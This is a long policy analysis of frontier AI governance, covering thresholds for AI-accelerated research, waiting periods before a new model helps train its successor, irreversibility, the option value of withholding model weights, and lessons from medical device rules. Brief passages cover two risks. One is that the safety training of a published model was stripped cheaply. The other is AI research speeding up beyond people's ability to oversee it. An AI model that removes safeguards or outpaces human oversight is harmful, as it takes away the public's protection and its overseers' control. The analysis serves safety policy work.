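| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates after the company uses the model in AI development |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate expected without significant help from AI, if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling |

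OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. To reach Critical on speed, a model would have to cut the time for such a step to about four weeks. A model can also reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, whatever the pace of progress. In either case, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's reason is that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight to catch them. If testing a model thoroughly takes eight weeks and a new generation arrives every four, testers finish with one model just as its second successor appears. This reason fits OpenAI's "plausible" criterion loosely, because the company describes the eventual harms as hard to predict. But losing the time to test for all the other dangers is a good enough reason to make an exception.

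A rate threshold also covers partial automation. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anterola and colleagues propose a three-step test as a common minimum that all three companies could accept. A model meets the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

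1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.
2. Calculate the company's normal rate of improvement, *r₀*, over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. A moving period, like a moving baseline for added harm, could hide a steady rise.
3. Divide the gain in score between the newest frontier model and its predecessor by the time between them. This gives the new rate, *r*. The company has crossed the threshold if *r*/*r₀* is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. If they are closer together, use an earlier model for the comparison.

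The paper applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 report. Mythos scored 161. The previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months older, so the paper compares Mythos with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos.

*r* = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

The normal rate is about 16.4 points a year, based on two earlier Claude models 16 points and 357 days apart. Mythos's rate was 2.66 times that, so it did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175 to do so. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6, ignoring the three-month rule, gives a ratio of 3.29.

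The paper argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent, because doubling the pace for a year adds a year of progress, and so does multiplying it by five for three months. The arithmetic is correct, but the two rules would treat a steady acceleration very differently. A company that moved at four times the normal pace for two years would make eight years of progress without ever reaching the fivefold threshold. The proposal works as a minimum, but a regulator who wanted to catch slower accelerations would also need to limit the total gain over a longer period.

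The test is also retrospective, so by the time Mythos has a score, Anthropic can already use it to build the next model. A company could lower its measured rate by releasing a model late, so the authors suggest that outside auditors may need to see internal models. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) instead proposes that developers look for early warning signs and pause when they find them, unless protective measures are already in place.

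The pace of AI progress is hard to measure, even with access to internal models' scores. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of this statement, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher true figure plausible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team then concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

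That estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old one without AI's extra help, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Anthropic may therefore be above or below its own threshold of two, but it is well short of five. Outsiders can do little to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

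### Waiting before a model helps build the next

A waiting period limits the pace without anyone having to measure it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait.

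Anthropic is trying a shorter delay on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the company might lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose that model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to two and a half times. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 150. With the new model, it could make up the missing 30 in 12 days. If the new model would instead make research six times as fast as unaided work, the same wait would set the company back 40 days.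 The rule therefore slows a company most when the new model is the biggest improvement.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait after each AI model would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's version would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so they are not independent.

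These figures look small by Amodei's own standard. In September he argued that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He points out that even if research stopped completely during each wait, the delays over six more generations of Claude would add up to only 84 days.

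A wait can still be useful if it gives testers time to examine a model before it influences its successor, but 14 days is short even for that. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had Critical hacking ability, so a 14-day wait could easily end before the tests do, while a 60-day wait probably would not.

The rule also needs to define "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could train a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. In his estimate for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

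### Most useful inventions disrupt something

If regulators could restrict any technology for being disruptive, they could have restricted cars, which ruined much of the horse trade, and spreadsheets, which replaced many clerks. Established businesses would have supported those restrictions. The word "disruption" is also vague. The Commission's examples of a serious disruption include "disruption in social and economic activities", so developers can't tell from the examples what to avoid.

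Disruption or speed should count as a reason to restrict a model only when someone can name the system at risk, estimate how much extra strain the model would put on it, and explain how a delay would help it cope. A business losing customers to something better does not count as a system breaking down, so this test would clearly not have justified restricting cars. Horse dealers lost their income, but people could still travel.

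The flaw-finding model is a much better candidate for restriction, because maintainers can count the flaws, estimate how quickly they can repair them, and judge whether a delay is long enough. At 150 repairs a month, they would fix only 450 of the 12,000 flaws during a three-month head start. The head start would be worth having if they could identify and repair the most dangerous flaws first, or if the model could also write reliable repairs.

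A delay also needs a purpose, or the slowest institution could hold up a technology indefinitely. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow AI made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He supports slowing down now because researchers could use the time.

Job losses remain a difficult case even with these conditions. A developer can't say how many jobs one model will eliminate, and if it withholds the model, employers may buy a competitor's. Expanding society's capacity to support people through a change of work looks more promising. Anthropic has proposed measures to do this, including wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would help people who lose work to any company's model.

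## Irreversibility: what cannot be undone, and the value of waiting

Before treating irreversibility as a reason to restrict a model, developers and regulators need to say what they would be unable to undo, and why. The European Commission would call a wrecked substation irreversible damage, but engineers can eventually replace it. The deaths of patients while the power is off are permanent. A developer can also never take back a model's weights after publishing them, though publishing them may do no harm.

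### Acts, outcomes and knowledge

An act, an outcome or the spread of knowledge can be irreversible. Publishing the flaw-finding model's weights is an irreversible act, and the deaths that follow an attack on a hospital are an irreversible outcome. Knowledge spreads when attackers learn how to exploit a flaw, and once somebody posts the method on a forum, it can keep spreading without the model.

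People also use the word in three senses. Sometimes nobody can undo the thing at all. Sometimes they could, but at a cost nobody will bear. And sometimes they could undo it eventually, but too late to prevent the harm. Here are four cases:

| | Impossible to undo | Too costly to undo | Impossible to undo in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Publishing the model's weights | Hosting the model until hospitals depend on it | |
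| Outcome | 400 patients die | | |
| Knowledge | | | Attack code for an unrepaired flaw spreads |

Hosted access is easy to reverse only while people can manage without it. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use a hosted model to look after their security for three years and let their own specialists go. The developer could still switch the model off in a minute, but the hospitals would then have nobody to repair their software.

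The attack code is in the last column because maintainers can make it useless by repairing the flaw. If attackers need two days and the repair takes two weeks, the repair comes too late for many victims. Instructions for making a new pathogen would belong in the first column, or close to it, because nobody can protect a whole population by sending out an update.

An irreversible act need not have an irreversible outcome. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and could not recall them now, but nobody has much reason to want it to. A reversible act can also lead to irreversible harm. A developer can withdraw a hosted model as soon as it learns that the model was used to attack a hospital, but this does not help patients who have already died. The developer has to be careful before it publishes weights because it gets only one chance, whereas there may be several chances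 to prevent deaths from an attack, for example by repairing the hospital's software or keeping paper records.

### Which harms are "instantaneous or irremediable"?

OpenAI's fifth criterion for tracking a capability is about outcomes. An outcome meets it if the severe harms are "immediately felt", or if they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate", as OpenAI puts it. Either is enough:

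| Harm | Immediately felt? | Beyond feasible repair? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve-agent attack kills thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both grounds |
| An attack destroys $200 billion of factory equipment, which the owners replace within two years | Yes | No | Yes, because it is sudden |
| AI research accelerates until people can no longer oversee it | Not necessarily | Potentially | Yes, if nobody can repair the results |
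| Scams take $5,000 each from 40 million people over several years | Not as a total | Mostly no | Probably not |

The third row is OpenAI's own example. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration is "potentially irremediable". That standard is looser than the criterion, which requires the harm to be inevitable once the outcome occurs.

Counting sudden but repairable harms makes sense, because safeguards have to be ready beforehand if nobody will have time to respond. The precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, also uses "or". It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Taken literally, that includes permanent changes too small to matter. OpenAI avoids this problem by making severity a separate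 criterion.

"Irremediable" covers the first two columns of the grid, since a remedy that costs too much isn't feasible. It is less clear whether it covers the third, because the criterion sets no deadline for the remedy.

The criterion also does not depend on whether a developer could recall the model, which OpenAI considers later. Releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, and testers should try fine-tuning a model if the company expects to publish its weights.

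Slow, cumulative harms are the most likely to fail on both grounds, but whether they do can depend on how someone describes them. The harm from the scams becomes severe only in total, over years during which banks and police can intervene. An assessor could instead count 40 million instantaneous harms, since each victim feels the loss at once, but no single one is severe.

Some slow harms also become irreparable at no obvious moment. Hospitals that have relied on the model for a year could easily go back to their old methods, but after ten years there may be no specialists left to rehire. Assessors who looked early would judge the harm remediable, and by the time it clearly wasn't, they could do little about it. A better rule would have them judge whether a feasible remedy will still exist when people are likely to notice the harm.

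### Every decision forecloses something

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under it, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein compares this to buying a financial option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price without having to buy it.

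This is much weaker than the principle Sunstein had rejected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong version requires regulators to act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Since both regulating and doing nothing create risks, it forbids every choice, and Sunstein called it "literally paralyzing".

The weaker principle also has a difficulty, which Sunstein (2008) describes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Every act is irreversible in some sense because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can't get the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. If we describe it narrowly enough, withholding a model is as irreversible as publishing it.

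Sunstein says that people who worry about irreversibility mean large changes for the worse that are permanent or nearly so. The line is not sharp, because people can restore many things, including forests, at some expense. Permanence alone doesn't call for a special policy, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent.

That leaves two useful ideas. The first is that staying flexible is valuable while information is missing, which applies to the decision to publish weights. The second is that some losses are different in kind from losing money. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species, and for AI, deaths are an obvious case. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make such things infinitely valuable, since people accept trade-offs even when protecting their children.

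Sunstein offers no formula for how much to spend on flexibility and warns that the burden may fall on the people least able to bear it. Flexibility can also be undesirable. A developer that keeps the option of publishing a model can still give in to investors who press for publication, so it may do better to bind itself in advance. This is part of the case for if-then commitments and a reason to worry when companies weaken them.

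Decisions can also become hard to reverse before anyone formally makes them. Sunstein discusses a 1989 court case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are much less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have barely started. An environmental study that arrives late may therefore change nothing. Similarly, if a developer tests a model a week before an announced launch, the results may not change its plans, even though it could still legally cancel.

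### The people who cannot wait

Withholding a model is irreversible for anyone it would have helped in the meantime. Suppose researchers need a model's weights to adapt it for work on a rare disease, and publishing them a year late delays a treatment by a year. Patients who die in that year lose as much as patients who die in an attack on a hospital, although nobody can identify them.

Even strong advocates of caution accept part of this objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued in a 2024 submission to the US government that developers should not publish model weights unless they are confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. MIRI (2024) also acknowledged that open access lets many more outside researchers study models and work on making them safer.

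Withholding a model's weights and publishing them can both have irreversible effects, but only publishing rules out the other choice later. A developer that withholds the weights this year can still publish them next year, though the year's benefit is lost for good. If that lost benefit includes enough lives, waiting may not be justified.

Some defenders of precaution think critics exaggerate how often taking a precaution is about as risky as not taking it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil drilling, which risks catastrophe, while saving energy instead carries "no appreciable risk". Such cases exist, but withholding a capable AI model is rarely one of them. Withholding the flaw-finding model from everyone, for example, would leave the hospitals' flaws in place for someone else to find.

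### Option value in two periods

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they don't yet know what the forest is worth, the profits from logging have to exceed its expected value by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later with better information.

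Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a developer must choose how to offer a model in each of two periods. All figures are benefits or losses to society as a whole. Publishing the weights brings 5 per period. But there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous in a way nobody yet understands, in which case publishing the weights in either period causes a loss of 80. Hosted access brings only 3 per period, but we assume for now that it is safe.

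| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 + 5 − 0.1 × 80 | 2 |
| Host first, learn nothing, then publish | 3 + 5 − 0.1 × 80 | 0 |
| Host in both periods | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Host first, learn whether the model is dangerous, then decide | 3 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 | 7.8 |

If the developer learns nothing, the best it can do is host the model in both periods, which is worth 6. If it finds out after the first period whether the model is dangerous, it can publish a safe model and keep hosting a dangerous one, which is worth 7.8. The difference of 1.8 is the *option value*, the value of keeping the choice open while learning. It comes entirely from the 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing raises the second period's benefit from 3 to 5.

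In his later account, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. Let *H* be the second-period value of hosting and *P* the second-period value of publishing for the first time:

option value = E[max(*H*, *P*)] − max(E[*H*], E[*P*])

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the developer can expect if it learns the truth before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it must choose knowing only the averages. Here *H* is always 3, while *P* is 5 for a safe model and −75 for a dangerous one, so *P* averages −3. The first term is 4.8 and the second is 3.

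The result is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the formula uses ordinary expected values.

With a 10% chance of danger, the developer should host the model first whether or not it expects to learn anything. With a 4% chance, the prospect of learning changes the first decision. Publishing now is worth 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, which beats hosting twice, so a developer that compared only those two plans would publish. But hosting first and then deciding is worth 3 + 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 3 = 7.92, so the developer should wait. Leaving out the option to decide later leads to the wrong first decision whenever the chance of danger is between about 2.6% and 5%, which is the mistake Henry identified.

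The argument for waiting depends on irreversibility. If the developer could recall published weights, and any loss came only in the second period, publishing first and recalling the model if it proved dangerous would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.8. The developer would then have no reason to wait, because it could learn just as much after publication and still act on what it learned.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that, beyond all-or-nothing choices like this one, the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits in one period for benefits in another.

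The figures used to calculate option value can also matter more than the option value itself. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified protecting more of them, but it mattered considerably less than more basic questions about what forests are worth to the rest of the world. For AI, the 10% and the loss of 80 are guesses, unlike timber prices. If the loss were 15 instead of 80, publishing now would be worth 8.5 and the developer shouldn't wait.

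### When waiting gains nothing

The option value is zero if the developer learns nothing during the first period. In this example it should still host the model, since 6 is better than 2, but it can't defend the delay by saying it will make a better decision next year. Amodei objected to the 2023 calls for a slowdown on similar grounds. A developer that withholds a model should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, and from what evidence.

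The option value also disappears if a rival will publish an equally capable model at the start of the second period, whatever the developer does. If such models are dangerous, the loss of 80 will follow anyway. Assuming that a second published copy adds no further harm, the developer should publish too, for the extra 2, whether the news is good or bad, so the news is worthless. If there is only an even chance that the rival will publish, the option value is halved to 0.9. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the value of a staged release depends partly on attackers' access to substitutes.

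Developers can easily abuse this argument. If each of five developers expects another to publish, all five may publish, even though none would have gone first. A forecast about rivals deserves at least as much scrutiny as a forecast about the model.

Waiting may not preserve an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, cites earlier work that sets three conditions for waiting to preserve one: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. A developer that withholds a model and never reconsiders does not meet the third condition. It has chosen to withhold the model permanently, and should count the benefits it gives up in every later period.

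Hosting limits losses only if nobody steals the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that thieves take them during the first period, and that theft does as much harm as publication. The expected loss is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which lowers the value of hosting first from 7.8 to 7.4. Hosting is still well ahead. But if a government's hackers were almost certain to get the weights, the developer would bear most of the risk of publication without its benefits.

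### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can delete its own copy of a model, but not the identical copies that other people have downloaded. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Regulators could therefore find a data centre large enough to train such a model much more easily than they could find everyone able to run one.

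Sharing weights with a small group is slightly easier to reverse. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. MIRI's 2024 submission cites two earlier leaks, of Meta's LLaMA-1 and a Mistral model, both of which became widely available without the developer's consent.

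Refusals trained into a model offer little protection after it is published. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Better elicitation can also make a published model more dangerous than it seemed on release. Defences may improve too, but the developer can no longer hold the model back until they do.

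MIRI thought there was probably no way to regain control of model weights once they were widely available. It mentioned two lines of research that might help if developers applied them before publishing the weights. One would make a model run only on particular hardware. The other would make a model hard to fine-tune for specified tasks, though this wouldn't make the model safe if it already had a dangerous ability.

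Once a model's weights are out, people can only try to prevent or repair the harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on tests in which developers, before releasing a model, retrain it to do harm. It also calls for tools that can trace harmful models and their actions in the real world. Tracing might help the police find a gang that used a model to attack a hospital, but the gang's suppliers would still have the model.

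The US government chose a form of waiting in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act as they became more capable. In Sunstein's terms, this kept the option of restricting models later while giving up little. The option covered only unpublished models, because those already published could no longer be withheld, whatever monitoring revealed about them.

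Barnett thinks a government may lose its options even earlier, when a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from different stages. The developer might delete them all but could not prove to a rival government that it had. This matters most for international agreements, because each country needs to know that the others have complied. A company deciding whether to publish can still gain a lot by keeping the weights private, even if it can't prove that it has the only copy.

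*The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including AI companies' political influence. Six are difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and the spread of untracked chips. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of more efficient training methods and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

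Better training methods are an example of irreversible knowledge. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 120 after four years at the lower rate, or about three after two years at the higher rate. This happens even if an existing model's weights stay private, so a capability can usually be withheld only for a limited time.

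A developer that waits usually keeps the weights private and can still publish them later. But a government that hasn't begun to track AI chips has to act now to keep its options open, because the chips spread while it waits and tracking them may become impossible.

Barnett argues that researchers can't yet say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before they train it, and recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. Taken alone, that advice could justify almost any restriction, which was Sunstein's complaint about the strong precautionary principle. Most of Barnett's proposals avoid this problem because governments could reverse them if the danger turned out to be small, for example by no longer tracking chips or requiring companies to report what their models can do. The proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips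 is harder to defend this way, because those buyers would have to rent computing power from large data centres, and some of the research they gave up while the limit applied would never happen.

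## Does the medical notion of irreversibility fit software?

Proposals for AI often borrow from doctors' and drug regulators' long-standing rules about permanent harm. Some of these ideas work well, but others fail because a medicine mostly affects the person who takes it, while a model can affect anyone its users can reach.

### Permanent harm in medicine

An *adverse event* is any undesirable experience a patient has with a medical product. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *What is a Serious Adverse Event?* lists the outcomes that make an event serious, including death, a substantial risk of dying, a hospital stay, a birth defect, and disability or permanent damage.

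Permanence is therefore only one way for an event to be serious. A patient who spends two nights in hospital with an allergic reaction has had a serious adverse event, even if they recover fully. A small scar is permanent but probably wouldn't count, because the damage has to substantially disrupt the person's life. The research definition in UNC's *Serious Adverse Event (SAE)*, a university glossary, includes "persistent or significant" disability, so a bad enough disability counts even if it is temporary.

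For devices, the FDA also counts events in which someone had to intervene to prevent permanent damage. AI regulators could usefully copy this, because the EU's two-day deadline for reporting irreversible disruption doesn't apply to an attack that engineers stop an hour before it would destroy a bank's records.

Relias Media's *What is a serious adverse event?* reprints one of the FDA's examples, an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) that damages the liver. Stopping the tablets is not enough because the drug is already in the body, so the patient needs an antidote in time. An older FDA page gives the example of a faulty infusion pump that lets a drug flow freely into a patient. A nurse can turn off the pump in seconds but can't remove the drug it has already delivered.

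Stopping a treatment and undoing its effect are therefore separate problems. After an operation to remove a kidney, there is nothing left to stop.

For some irreversible operations, the law requires safeguards beforehand. US rules for federally funded sterilisations require at least 30 days between consent and surgery, with exceptions for premature births and emergency abdominal surgery. Hospitals that transplant kidneys from living donors must give each donor an independent advocate. The extra time and advice would be useless after the operation. However, the waiting period causes some women who want to be sterilised to miss the chance.

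### Small doses first

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose on a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

Many phase 1 cancer trials use a rule called 3+3. Doctors give three patients a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and doctors raise the dose only if none of those three has a severe reaction. If two or more patients have severe reactions at any dose, the doctors stop raising it.

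If a dose severely harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

This is 91% for a dose that harms one patient in ten and still 17% for a dose that harms half, so the rule is far from perfect. It is useful mainly because the doctors commit to it before they see any results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad reaction.

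Testing in steps protects people only if the harm from one step appears before the next begins. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. If the doctors had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

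### What a rollback restores

Software engineers can undo mistakes in ways that doctors cannot, which is the best reason to think that software mistakes are less permanent than medical ones. Engineers keep backups, *roll back* a faulty program to an earlier version, and send out *patches* that repair it. In a *staged rollout*, they give an update to perhaps 1% of users before everyone else. If a bad update breaks a word processor, they can have it working exactly as before the next day.

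But these tools restore only the program and don't undo any effects it may already have had elsewhere. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which someone had to repair by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

A rollback can even make things worse. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital began making unintended stock trades. Engineers removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which set off the same fault there. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and restoring the software could not cancel the trades.

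| What went wrong | What restoring the program does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system pays the wrong account | Prevents more wrong payments | The recipient has the money, though the bank may recover some |
| It publishes patients' records | Closes the leak | Other people have copies |
| It sets an infusion pump too high | Corrects the next dose | The drug is in the patient, who may need an antidote |

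In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a similar argument about AI *agents*, models that take actions such as moving money or running code. They explain that a bank can hold money in reserve against bad loans because money can make up for the loss, but no reserve can make a leaked dataset private again.

### Software that is a medical device

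European law already applies the medical notion of irreversibility to software. Under Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of a person's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III, the highest, if they may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

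Manufacturers can certify class I devices themselves, but software in a higher class needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives a calculator for cancer-drug doses as an example of class III. The manufacturer might correct a mistake in the formula within an hour, but that doesn't lower the class, because "irreversible" in Rule 11 refers to harm to the patient.

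The wording doesn't require an "irreversible" deterioration to be serious. Read literally, it puts a program in class III if its mistake could lead a dentist to pull out one healthy tooth, but only in class IIb if the worst result would be three months in hospital followed by a full recovery. The FDA's list handles this better by requiring permanent damage to be significant.

Regulators from several countries take a different approach through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Its 2014 grid combines the patient's situation with the job that the software does:

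| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

IV is the highest category here. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a medical technology trade association, quotes the definitions. Software *drives* clinical management if it helps doctors make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or decide which patients to see first. It *informs* clinical management if its output won't trigger immediate or near-term action.

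Suppose a program reads brain scans from people who may be having a stroke. The situation is critical, because a missed stroke can kill the patient or cause permanent brain damage. The manufacturer could sell the program for any of three purposes:

| Intended purpose | Rule 11, read literally | International grid | Proposed new Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the stroke | III | IV | III |
| Move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list | III | III | IIb |
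| Collect earlier scans and test results for the radiologist | III | II | IIa |

Rule 11 depends on what the doctor's decision could do to the patient, while the grid also depends on how much the program contributes to that decision. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) draws on the grid and allows lower classes for the second and third purposes. Representatives of the member states have endorsed the guidance, but it is not legally binding.

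The last column comes from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the rules for medical devices. COCIR objects that the proposed categories overlap. Since the strictest applicable rule determines the class, all three versions might still end up in class III. A manufacturer could also try to get a lower class by writing "informs" in the product description.

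COCIR would make the class depend on professional oversight instead. The stroke program would be in class III if nobody checked its output and class IIa if a radiologist did. This is easier to audit, although COCIR's members have an interest in lower classes. This rule works badly for the version that sorts scans. If the program wrongly puts a stroke at the bottom of the list, a radiologist will eventually look at the scan, but the patient may have suffered permanent damage by then.

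The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's proposed reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks.

Neither version of Rule 11 would help much with general-purpose models, because the class depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to be used for. A developer that sells a chatbot for writing and programming may not be selling a medical device, even if the chatbot can read a brain scan as well as the stroke program. Capability evaluations exist partly to find abilities the developer never intended.

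### What developers can borrow

The distinction between stopping a treatment and undoing its effects applies to AI, since attack code a user has saved will still work after the developer cuts off access. Before allowing access, the developer should list the effects that would continue after it switched the model off and identify who could deal with them. If only hospital engineers can repair the affected software, they need to hear about its flaws before the model's users do.

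Severity grades also transfer well to software if they describe what happens to people. A ten-minute failure of the alarms in an intensive care unit is more serious by the FDA's outcomes than a week-long failure of a photo app, though an engineer might rank the app failure higher because it affects more computers.

Raising exposure in steps works for accidents, but the early steps have to be larger than people may expect. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 users. Each step must also last long enough for the harm to appear. An error in a drug dose may show within hours, but thieves may keep a stolen database for months before using it.

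Stopping rules are probably the most useful thing to copy. The developer of the flaw-finding model could send 100 disguised harmful requests through its own monitoring system each week and promise to suspend access if more than two got through. It would know in advance what counted as failure, and it wouldn't have to wait for a real attack to find out that its monitoring had failed.

If-then commitments already use this idea, but companies can rewrite them. Large drug trials have a partial remedy in an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping, while the company paying for the trial usually doesn't see them. An AI developer could give a similar committee its monitoring data and publish any recommendation to suspend access.

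### Where the comparison breaks down

A person who joins a drug trial learns about the known risks and agrees to take them. The flaw-finding model's users can agree to its terms, but if one of them attacks a hospital, the patients there had no chance to consent. Medicine faces a similar problem when researchers want to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, and US rules require the researchers to consult the community where the trial will take place. For a model on the public internet, that community is more or less everyone, so an independent review would have to take the place of consent.

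Dose is a harder problem because giving a model to fewer people doesn't limit what each of them can do with it, whereas giving a patient less of a drug limits how much can act on the body. If the developer gives the flaw-finding model to 1% of its customers, a criminal among them can still get attack code that works on every hospital in the country.

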